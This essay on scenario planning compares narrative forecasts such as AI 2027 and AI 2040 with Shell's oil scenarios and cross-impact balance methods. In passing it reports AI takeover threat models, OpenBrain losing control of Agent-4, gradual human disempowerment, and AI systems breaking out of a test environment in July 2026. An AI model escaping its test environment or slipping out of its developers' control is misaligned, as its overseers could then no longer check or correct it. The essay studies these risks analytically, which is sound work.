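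More than a year earlier, Abram Demski had offered one reply to this in a LessWrong comment on Buterin's essay. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, so faults in a particular plan prove little. Kaveh rejects this reasoning because it treats the world as a chessboard, where we can expect the better player to win without knowing how. He thinks that transport, materials and the risk of discovery limit even a very clever planner. The two disagree about an interaction, namely how much extra intelligence helps when physical work is slow. AI 2027 gives its answer in only a few paragraphs, where it has the least space to defend it.

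### Writing a story to test a plan

The AI Futures Project draws a different lesson from the effort of writing scenarios, which is that the writing exposes mistakes. It set out this idea in October 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The project lists six weaknesses that this can reveal:

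- The proposal appeals to values that nobody opposes, such as democratic development of AI, without describing what anyone would do.
- It relies on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier technological changes, but an AI that can do any mental job could take the new jobs too.
- It stops too early. A plan to reach advanced AI before China often does not include what the winner would do next.
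- It depends on someone acting against their own interests, such as a government that signs a treaty and never looks for a way out.
- It contradicts itself or the proposer's own predictions.
- It misses the main problem. Making developers liable for harm might do little at the moment when OpenBrain has to choose between losing control of Agent-4 and losing its lead.

For the fourth weakness, the writer considers how actors respond to one another by asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A reader of the post objected that the question works badly for leaders who act on impulse, and gave American tariffs as an example.

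The project's best evidence for the method comes from its own work. While writing their next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The realisation also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

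A story is useful for exposing this kind of omission because the order of events makes it obvious that a tool must exist before anyone can use it. It is less useful for finding interactions that would appear only on another path. If the story had placed the pause after the verification technology for some unrelated reason, the team would have had no reason to notice that the pause depended on the technology.

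The project acknowledges four drawbacks of scenarios. Readers can get caught up in details, since a scenario does not separate confident claims from guesses, and a writer cannot easily include a 38% chance of the government nationalising AI. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they have glossed over. They may also anchor on one future that is not very likely, which the project thinks is perhaps the biggest risk. It recommends using outside reviewers and writing many scenarios with different starting points.

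### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the scenario it had been writing, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, while AI 2027 was a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. They make all AI research public, which lets each country check on the other and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the central idea as a "verified slowdown". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan was meant to deal with five problems: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons.

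The plan shows that a narrative can include an interaction between changes when its writers look for one. The two countries keep building data centres during the deal. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after a hundredfold increase, a step from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about five weeks. The deal makes the world safer while it lasts, but the computing power added during it would make a collapse more dangerous.

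The team proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would have switches that could disable them. Kokotajlo also suggested that each country could build its data centres near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, the owners would destroy their own equipment to keep the other country from seizing it, and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had at the start.

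GO-Science assumed that British policy would not change. The AI 2040 team instead assumed that the government would follow their recommendations, and Kokotajlo described the scenario as deliberately somewhat optimistic about the government's choices. This assumption makes sense in a plan, but it fixes the driver that many readers would consider least certain. According to Lawfare, the team first put the chance that governments would follow Plan A at 15%, then raised it to 18% after AI systems broke out of a test environment that July.

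Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American regulation would probably come first and make a deal more likely. This is another interaction, between domestic and international policy, and the team did not write it into the story despite scrutinizing the scenario at length. He also thought that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, might be right that the project's emphasis on a race with China strengthens the idea that such a race is winnable.

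Readers found other fixed assumptions. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wrote that the scenario needs political leaders to accept by 2028 that AI and the rivalry with China are inseparable. The same reader noticed that no government in the scenario takes over the AI companies, although public anger at them would make this an easy campaign promise. On Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, another reader wanted more about a world in which AI can no longer speed up its own improvement.

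The LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* centred on the further possibility that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Publishing all research would then spread the method, and a treaty about data centres would not contain it. The critic who raised this wanted legally enforced secrecy. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew the method, each could run the AI in secret and the treaty would be hard to verify. Openness makes the treaty easier to verify but the method harder to contain, and which effect matters more depends on how much computing power a superhuman AI turns out to need.

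### A future without a leading AI

AI 2027 and AI 2040 both concern a race towards superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) instead describes how people can lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures spread through human minds. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

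The argument depends on how these systems interact. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please voters. Those companies can then lobby for rules that favour further automation, and AI-written media can make the change seem normal. In the past, one system has helped to correct another, as when voters restrained companies. If all three depend less on people at the same time, none is well placed to correct the others.

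*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that obedient AI would not prevent humans from losing influence over society, because each company and government may be using it as intended. Someone who read only *AI 2027* might think that solving the technical problem of making AI obey its developers would remove most of the danger.

The paper achieves this partly by being less specific than AI 2027, which makes it harder to criticise. It has no month-by-month sequence to check against events, and it leaves open how strong the links between the three systems are. It also has one main cause, the replacement of people by AI, but unlike in AI 2027, the consequences of that cause act on one another and no single company's decision settles the outcome.

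### How the predictions have turned out

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a history of the following years written one year at a time, each building on the last. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that it got many things wrong, but credit it with predicting four developments more than a year before ChatGPT: AI models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power to answer each question, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. These successes show that he foresaw some important changes, but without a success rate they don't show how much to trust the rest of the scenario.

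In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months.

Judgements about 2026 are less formal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents early that year, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write the scenario and so is not an independent judge. Marcus had thought it unlikely that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that by August 2026 AI was writing huge amounts of code at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither had fully automated its research. His account also bears on the scenario's assumption of a single leader.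 Harms had predicted that the leading companies would stay close together, and by Kokotajlo's account at least two of them were doing similar things.

Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of very advanced AI was 2027 when the team began writing, 2028 when they published, as late as 2030 towards the end of 2025, and about 2028 again by August 2026. When the date moved later, one critic told the Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that people were starting to recognise the "enormous inertia in the real world". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November the project expected an AI able to match an AI company's staff in 2027.

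These grades concern how fast AI is improving, the driver that changes on its own in AI 2027. Harms agreed in advance with the scenario's account of mid-2025 and late 2026 but disagreed with much of what follows, so accurate early predictions are only weak evidence for the scenario over its rivals. Buterin, Davidson and Kaveh dispute its claims about who controls the strongest systems and whether anyone can defend against them, and those claims mostly concern 2028 to 2030.

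## How past scenarios turned out

The most disputed parts of AI 2027 are about future years, but people can compare older scenarios with what happened. When events differ from a scenario, its writers may have left out an important driver, misjudged the size or timing of a change, or missed an interaction between changes. Only a missed interaction directly supports the criticism of narrative scenarios, because forecasters who don't use narratives also get sizes and dates wrong.

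### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed oil supply would fall short around 1975, when producer governments and oil companies were due to renegotiate prices. In its three versions, companies solved the problem, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. The B family, which included the "three miracles" scenario, assumed there would be enough oil. By 1973 the planners considered a disruption certain. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

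In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab producers cut output and refused to sell to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's planners had expected the disruption about two years later, and they had expected a price negotiation to set it off, not a war. But their analysis did include the way a war's effect would depend on how tight the oil market was. In earlier crises, Wack explains, producers elsewhere could always pump more. Once demand had used up the spare capacity, the same kind of crisis would cause a shortage.

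Shell's scenarios were much less accurate about the size of the oil price rise. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives the figures from Shell's internal documents. In January 1971, its planners could not imagine a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973, their highest scenario, called "Energy Crisis", reached $6.15. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with that. He adds that the effects on growth and inflation were worse than Shell's operating companies had expected. Many at Shell had also feared that oil producers would struggle to recycle their surplus revenue through the world economy, but this did not become a serious problem.

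The planners did examine how the oil shock might combine with the business cycle. They simulated a shock before, during and after a downturn, and as a result prepared for a much worse slump than they otherwise would have. Professional forecasters using economic models paid less attention to this interaction. Wack cites a review by Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who found that forecasts made from 1973 to early 1974 did not predict the recession. Forecasters then misread it as an "energy spasm", attributing a severe recession to one cause.

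### What Shell did with its scenarios

Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. The business magazine strategy+business credits Wack's team with alerting Shell's directors to the 1973 crisis, the larger price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

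Wack himself claimed less for the scenarios. In the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them, and he wrote that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. The figure of billions is also hard to assess without an estimate of what Shell would have earned without the scenarios. Some managers might have cancelled refineries anyway once oil prices quadrupled.

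Historians disagree too. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), Thomas Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations and regards the method more as a product of business school teaching. Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers and British government records, argues that the scenarios did influence the company and, indirectly, the government's response to the crisis. He also notes that other oil companies were warning governments about shortages. Shell was therefore not alone in foreseeing trouble, although its rivals may have had a less detailed account of it.

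Turnbull argues that Shell used the scenarios to persuade as well as to plan. The company wanted consuming countries to save oil, because producers would have less power over customers who needed less of it. This makes the scenarios harder to score, because if governments had acted on the warning early enough, the crisis might have been milder and the scenario would have looked wrong.

Jefferson's memoir supports the view that the scenarios affected decisions, but mainly by reducing "ill-founded optimism for heavy investment". In 1975 he used them to persuade Shell's chemicals planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks and that demand had not recovered. In 1981 he used the "Hard Times" scenario to talk the European refining business out of expanding.

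Jefferson's account of 1979 contradicts the popular one. In March 1976 he suspected that opposition to the Shah of Iran would lead to his overthrow, and only one member of the scenario team agreed. The team's June 1978 book mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, but Jefferson thinks that Wack and Newland were too optimistic and prepared too late for the later fall in prices. He also thinks they took too little notice of the risk of instability in the Middle East, even though it had been raised within their own team.

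Jefferson's Hard Times scenario, which Shell's European organisation issued in November 1979, described a sharp rise in oil prices, then a fall, then a modest recovery. Prices roughly followed that pattern for the next seven years. The scenario included a feedback loop in which expensive oil causes recessions, which reduce demand for oil. A story can evidently describe such a loop when its writer looks for one. This favourable account is Jefferson's own, and prices had already risen when he wrote the scenario, so the successful part of the forecast was the fall.

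Shell's investment in nuclear power was its most expensive mistake in this record. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the market, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. In May 1976 the planners still expected nuclear power to triple by 1980. Two years later they decided that it could not grow much, because reactors took too long to plan and build.

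The planners were right that oil would become expensive, but they seem to have missed how the effect of its price depended on construction times. A high oil price helps a reactor only if the price is still high when the reactor opens. Jefferson recalls that some people had noticed the long lead times in 1971, along with problems of safety and of connecting reactors to the grid. The scenario did not reflect these concerns.

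### Scenarios for British energy

In October 1986 Shell's British company published scenarios for the period to 2010. Its planners expected renewable energy to make a minor contribution, probably only if energy prices were high, and thought wind power would be small but growing by the end of the period. They were right about wind, which supplied about 3% of Britain's electricity in 2010.

A second set, in November 1989, gave more weight to a future in which environmental concern would reshape industry. Jefferson quotes its expectation that the electricity industry would look to conservation and renewables "rather than large new greenfield projects". During the 1990s, however, British companies built many new gas-fired power stations, and gas rose from about 1% of electricity generation in 1990 to nearly 40% in 2000. Several changes had coincided. The government had broken up and sold the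 state electricity industry, gas was cheap, new turbines were more efficient, and the European Community had lifted its restrictions on burning gas in power stations. Private companies that wanted quick returns could now choose a technology that was cheap and quick to build. Each change would probably have mattered less without the others.

Shell's planners correctly expected coal to decline but were wrong about what would first replace it. They seem to have missed an interaction between changes, though a gas-based future may have appeared elsewhere in their set of scenarios.

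Some of Shell's later global scenarios included developments that later occurred. In one of the two from 1992, solar and other renewable power was cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020, as it was in reality. In one of the two from 1998, the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the United States did not, which also happened. But in the other 1998 scenario, the treaty worked by consensus. A pair of scenarios that covers both cooperation and its failure will include a correct outcome either way, so a judge would need to know which future its writers thought more likely before calling the set accurate.

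### The Year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* is easier to score, because it lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "Not Yet". Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

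The experts rated cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes among the best forecasts. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

The threshold was strict. If five of the eight experts rated a forecast 2 and the other three rated it 3, the average would be 2.375 and the forecast would fail, even though most experts thought it had come true. Many forecasts were also vague, and the experts disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

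Even so, Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They described a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than those, at least 83 of the 100 should have arrived. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no way to tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

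Accuracy differed greatly by subject. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily getting cheaper and more capable. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which led to further improvements.

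This is a feedback loop, so the forecasters did best in a field where changes strongly reinforced one another. They didn't need to understand the loop, because it produced a steady trend that they could extend. That is encouraging for forecasts of AI capability, which also rely on trends in cost and computing power, but less helpful for forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or politics, where no such trend exists.

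Outside electronics, Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, notes that people were still not mining the oceans or living under them. He argues that anyone who extended the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would also have overestimated the size of the changes. He explains the failed prediction of automated grocery stores differently, saying they were technically possible but customers did not want them. The United States had also tested nuclear explosives for digging, but people feared the fallout. In both cases the effect of a technology depended on public attitudes, which a list of inventions leaves out.

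The list was not a story, however, so it provides little evidence about whether stories hide interactions. The book's broader picture of the future rested on what Kahn and Wiener called a "multifold trend". *The future between leisure and alienation*, an article on the book, describes this as a set of related trends, some centuries old, which Kahn and Wiener extended into a post-industrial society. They therefore considered many drivers and thought of them as connected. But if all the trends continue together, readers cannot see what would happen if one stopped, just as they cannot separate drivers that a workshop has put into one cluster.

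### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range analysis for the government, published its first Global Trends report in 1997. Each edition covers the next 15 to 20 years. In 2012 The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* reprinted part of an assessment by Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who doubted that anyone could do much better than chance over such periods. They still wanted the Council to try, by giving probabilities that others could check.

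The 1997 report, which looked ahead to 2010, correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq. It also predicted that North Korea would be transformed and that military tension on the peninsula would end, but North Korea instead tested nuclear weapons. The report predicted that internal problems would stop China from becoming the dominant military power in its region by 2010. Horowitz and Tetlock call this technically correct, but point out that the Council did not fully recognise China's rise until its 2004 report, when the rise was already obvious. The analysts had included China as a driver but underestimated its growth.

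The reports of 1997 and 2000 also underestimated terrorism. Neither mentioned al-Qaeda, although the second had a paragraph on the terrorist threat to the United States. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that people knew the threat from non-state groups was growing, but that there "wasn't enough imagination" to foresee anything like the attacks of September 2001.

The attacks also show why a correct prediction may be weak evidence. The United States invaded Iraq and removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and might not have done so without the attacks. An analyst could have predicted the end of his rule without foreseeing the attacks or the invasion, or how the attacks would make the invasion more likely. Horowitz and Tetlock observe that long-range forecasters who turn out to be right are rarely right for the right reasons.

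In 1997 the Council's analysts deliberately concentrated on gradual change because they considered disruptive events too rare and too hard to predict. In 2000 they added a page of "significant discontinuities" that they had not built into the scenarios. The page included domestic turmoil in Egypt, which happened in 2011, and an alliance of China, India and Russia, which had not happened when Horowitz and Tetlock wrote. Readers could learn from such a page that a shock was possible, but not how it would interact with other changes. The effects of turmoil in Egypt, for instance, would depend on food prices, the strength of its neighbours and American policy.

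A long list of possible shocks also makes it easy to claim success later, as does hedging. Horowitz and Tetlock counted 220 uses of "could" in the report on 2025 and 110 in the report on 2020. Readers may take the word to mean anything from a tiny chance to more than 50%.

Horowitz and Tetlock accept that some of these criticisms are unfair. The National Intelligence Council's analysts did not try to improve their record with easy predictions, such as peace between France and Germany, and writing the reports brought them into contact with outside experts. The analysts also acknowledged in their *Global Trends* report on 2040 that the future would invariably unfold in ways they had not foreseen.

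Horowitz and Tetlock suggest every scenario should come with signposts, meaning events that would show whether the world was moving towards it. If analysts imagine a civil war in China in 2023, they should say what people ought to see in 2013 and 2014 if one were coming. Signposts could also help test an interaction between changes. A planner who thinks unemployment leads to protest only where welfare is weak could name countries with strong and weak welfare systems in advance, then watch what happens in each.

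### Do scenarios improve decisions?

People who use scenarios to widen their thinking may benefit from them even if every story turns out wrong. Shell's experience is poor evidence for this, because there is no comparable company that planned without scenarios. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) argue that anecdotes about successful uses are not enough to show that a method works. Controlled experiments can provide better evidence.

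In a 2013 study of graduate management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with traditional planning tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words, more than the traditional tools did. The full scenario process also improved the quality of the students' decisions.

Two years later Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported three field experiments with experts who evaluated long-range investments. After using a scenario, the experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how well it did in that scenario. Using several scenarios did not make them less confident overall, which is evidence against Schoemaker's view that scenarios counteract overconfidence. But it did make them more likely to favour flexible investments, which can be adapted if circumstances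 change.

Min Gong and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. All used software to explore many options, but some saw the future presented as forecasts and others as scenarios. The two groups explored the options in similar ways. Those who saw scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

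Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that scenarios can change decisions, often in a sensible direction, but they do not show that the participants understood how drivers interact. A manager can choose a flexible investment because the future looks uncertain, without knowing which combination of changes would cause trouble. The Phadnis experiments also suggest that experts who follow whatever scenario they have read will miss what it omits. If a scenario leaves out the case in which two drivers combine to ruin an investment, they will probably judge the investment too favourably.

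### What would count as evidence

The record of past scenarios is a biased sample. People remember Shell's scenarios because something like them happened, and a company whose scenarios failed has little reason to publish them. Hindsight also makes missed interactions look more obvious than they were. Once Britain had built its gas-fired power stations, it was easy to see that privatisation, cheap gas and better turbines belonged together, but in 1989 a planner would have had to pick that combination out of many others that never mattered.

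A fairer test would be to run the experiment suggested earlier, in which one team writes stories and another works without them, and check the results years later. Historians who had seen neither team's work would list the interactions that had mattered most, and judges would count how many of them each team had found.

Suppose the historians list 20 interactions, and the scenarios contain 6 of them. That number alone would not support the charge against stories, because the other team might also have found 6, in which case the difficulty would lie in the subject. If the other team found 12, stories would look worse, unless that team had listed hundreds of possibilities, as a planner could by extending the Council's page of discontinuities. The judges would therefore also have to count each team's predictions of interactions that did not occur.

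Nobody seems to have systematically compared scenarios with conventional forecasts, but there are a few rough comparisons from the 1970s. In early 1971 a panel of American business executives expected inflation of nearly 4.5% a year in the 1970s and no recession worse than the mild one of 1960–61. Inflation averaged about 7%, and the recession of 1973–75 was much worse. Shell's planners, who asked how an oil shortage would combine with a downturn, had a better picture of the decade than either those executives or the forecasters whom McNees reviewed. However, both comparisons come from an article by Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario planning, and he chose cases in which conventional forecasting had failed.

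## Methods that check drivers against one another

Several methods require a group to check every pair of drivers on its list against each other, as Shell's planners did with oil and the business cycle, before anyone writes a story.

### Striking out impossible pairs

General morphological analysis goes back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who used it in the 1940s to work through possible designs for jet engines. A group lists its drivers and the possible states of each. It then compares the states two at a time and strikes out any pair that could not exist together, leaving only the combinations that contain no struck-out pair. GO-Science used this check in 2023 to cut its 32 combinations to 13.

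The method saves work because there are far fewer pairs of states than full combinations. Ten drivers with three states each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 6,561 combinations.

A pairwise consistency check either keeps or rejects each pair of states, so it treats an unlikely but possible pair the same as a common one. It also misses contradictions that appear only when three states are combined. For example, a government can cut taxes and raise spending by borrowing more, cut taxes and borrow less by spending less, or raise spending and borrow less by raising taxes. Each pair passes the check, but the government cannot do all three unless growth or some other income pays for them.

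### From yes or no to how much

In cross-impact analysis, analysts also estimate which drivers affect which others, and how strongly. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer tried the idea in a game called "Future", which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, published the method in 1968.

Gordon and Hayward's matrix has a row and a column for each possible event. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then judge for each cell whether the row's event would make the column's event more or less likely, how strongly, and how soon. A computer picks an event at random, decides by a weighted draw whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts again. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened is its revised probability.

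Suppose experts give a serious AI accident a 30% chance and a binding AI treaty a 20% chance, and think an accident would raise the chance of a treaty to 50%. If the computer simulates the accident first, the average chance of a treaty is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 29%. If it simulates the treaty first, the chance is 20%. With both orders equally common, the revised chance of a treaty is about 24.5%.

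The experts may already have had accidents in mind when they put the chance of a treaty at 20%. If so, the matrix counts the effect of an accident twice. For 20% to be right overall, the chance of a treaty without an accident would have to be about 7%, because 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 is about 0.2. Few experts would do this calculation before filling in a matrix.

### Cross-impact balances

In 2006 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, of the University of Stuttgart, published a version that needs no probabilities, called cross-impact balances. The method suits subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through in their heads, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that developed it.

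Experts score how each state of each driver promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, typically from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination, the analyst takes the chosen state of every driver and ignores the rest. The total for any state is then the sum of the scores it receives from the chosen states of the other drivers:

total for state *s* of driver *j* = sum, over every other driver *i*, of the score that the chosen state of *i* gives to *s*

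A combination is consistent if, for every driver, no other state has a higher total than the chosen one. In practice, a computer repeats the test for every combination.

This example has three drivers with two states each. Progress in AI capability is fast or slow, adoption is wide or narrow, and international cooperation is close or weak. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

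| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Wide adoption | Narrow adoption | Close cooperation | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | – | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | – | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wide adoption | +2 | −2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Narrow adoption | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Close cooperation | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Weak cooperation | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

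Fast progress promotes wide adoption because better systems have more uses, but it hinders close cooperation because governments fear falling behind. Wide adoption promotes fast progress because sales pay for research, and it promotes close cooperation because firms that sell abroad want common rules. Close cooperation slows progress a little because governments agree to limit the riskiest projects, but it helps adoption because people trust systems that meet a common standard.

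The combination of fast progress, wide adoption and weak cooperation is consistent because each state scores higher than its alternative. Fast progress gets +2 from wide adoption and +1 from weak cooperation, a total of +3, while slow progress gets −3. Wide adoption gets +2 and −1 from the other two states, a total of +1, while narrow adoption gets −1. Weak cooperation also gets +2 and −1, a total of +1, while close cooperation gets −1.

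The next table gives the total for the chosen state of each driver. In this example, the other state's total is always the same number with the opposite sign, so a negative number means that the other state has the higher total.

| Progress, adoption, cooperation | Total for progress | Total for adoption | Total for cooperation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, wide, close | +1 | +3 | −1 | No |
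| Fast, wide, weak | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, narrow, close | −3 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Fast, narrow, weak | −1 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Slow, wide, close | −1 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Slow, wide, weak | −3 | −3 | −3 | No |
| Slow, narrow, close | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow, narrow, weak | +1 | +3 | −1 | No |

Only two of the eight combinations pass, and they are mirror images because the scores for opposite states are too. In these two, each state of progress appears with only one state of adoption and one of cooperation, so a writer could turn either into a single-driver plot, even though every driver in the matrix affects every other. A thorough search can therefore produce a plot with one apparent cause. These scores would also give a group a reason to leave out highly capable AI in a cooperative world, which is one of the gaps in GO-Science's 2026 set.

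That reason depends on a single judgement. Suppose the experts decide that wide adoption gives close cooperation +2 and weak cooperation −2, instead of +1 and −1. In a world of fast progress and wide adoption, close and weak cooperation then tie at zero, so both combinations pass. If the scores are +3 and −3, only the combination with close cooperation passes. Experts who agree that trade helps cooperation could easily differ by two points on how much it helps. Practitioners therefore ask them to explain in writing the mechanism behind each score. Other people can then dispute the score in a particular cell, which is harder to do with a paragraph of a story.

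### What the scores leave out

Adding up scores assumes that each driver's influence stays the same whatever states the other drivers are in. The method can still capture some interactions, because it selects a state only when that state's total is the highest. In Wack's oil example, large reserves and a strong need for money could each give high production +1, while small reserves and a weak need could each give it −2. High production then has a positive total only when a country has both large reserves and a strong need for money.

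Other interactions do not fit any set of scores. For example, people misjudge AI if they trust systems that fail or reject systems that work. To represent this, the scores for trust and unreliable AI must have a positive sum, as must those for distrust and reliable AI. The scores for trust and reliable AI must have a negative sum, as must those for distrust and unreliable AI. But both pairs of sums use the same four scores, whose total cannot be both positive and negative. A group can avoid this problem by merging trust and reliability into one driver with four states, but only if it already suspects the interaction.

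"Consistent" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary scenario planning. A combination that fails the test is under pressure to change, but it need not contradict itself and could last for years.

The combination of fast progress, narrow adoption and weak cooperation fails the test on two drivers, and the outcome depends on which driver changes first. If adoption catches up first, the result is fast progress, wide adoption and weak cooperation, which is stable. If investors lose patience first, progress slows and cooperation becomes easier, which leads to slow progress, narrow adoption and close cooperation. The scores don't include the speed of either change, so a planner can't use them to predict which outcome will follow. A government might care more about the few unstable years before either outcome than about the outcome itself, particularly if it expects AI to change quickly.

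Filling in the matrix also takes a lot of work. GO-Science's six drivers, each with five points on its scale, would need 750 scores, far more judgements than a writer makes when linking the same drivers in a single chain.

### The climate panel's storylines

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, published 40 emissions scenarios from six modelling teams, drawn from the four families of stories described earlier, and called them all "equally valid". The IPCC team accepted that the number of possible futures was infinite and "consciously applied" Occam's razor, the principle that simpler accounts are better, to choose among them. These experts thus adopted simplicity as a rule, whereas Lombrozo found that students preferred it beyond what the evidence supported.

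*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) used cross-impact balances to check the panel's scenarios. The method built a very large number of combinations of the panel's assumptions and ranked them by internal consistency. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. Futures in which the world develops by burning a great deal of fossil fuel scored well but were under-represented in the panel's set.

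Vanessa Schweizer had begun this work as a doctoral student of Granger Morgan, who, with David Keith, had argued that storylines narrow people's view of the future. The earlier version, which Schweizer summarised in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, explains more about why the storylines differed. Some described self-reinforcing trends, and others unstable periods of transition. The very carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, and remained so when Schweizer changed the scores.

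The lowest-emission scenarios, in which a fast-growing world moves away from fossil fuels, did much better when Schweizer scored the influence of global environmental policy as stronger. The panel had excluded new climate policies from its scenarios by design, as GO-Science later excluded new British policies. This exclusion therefore removed much of what would have made the low-emission world internally consistent. Schweizer recommended treating energy and emissions policies as separate drivers.

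Schweizer noted that emissions had been tracking the highest rates the panel had considered, which seemed to support the finding. But growth in global emissions slowed sharply during the 2010s. The method had identified a future that deserved more attention, though being consistent did not make that future the most likely one. Kemp-Benedict thought the technique should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

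Energy researchers have since used cross-impact balance analysis. The review *Socio-technical energy scenarios* covers 13 reports that used the method, and sorts what their writers said about it into seven kinds of promise and seven kinds of challenge. Those writers had chosen the method, so their opinions do not show that it finds more of the interactions that later matter. More recently, Song, Zhang and Lu applied it to paths towards carbon neutrality in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition Scenarios*.

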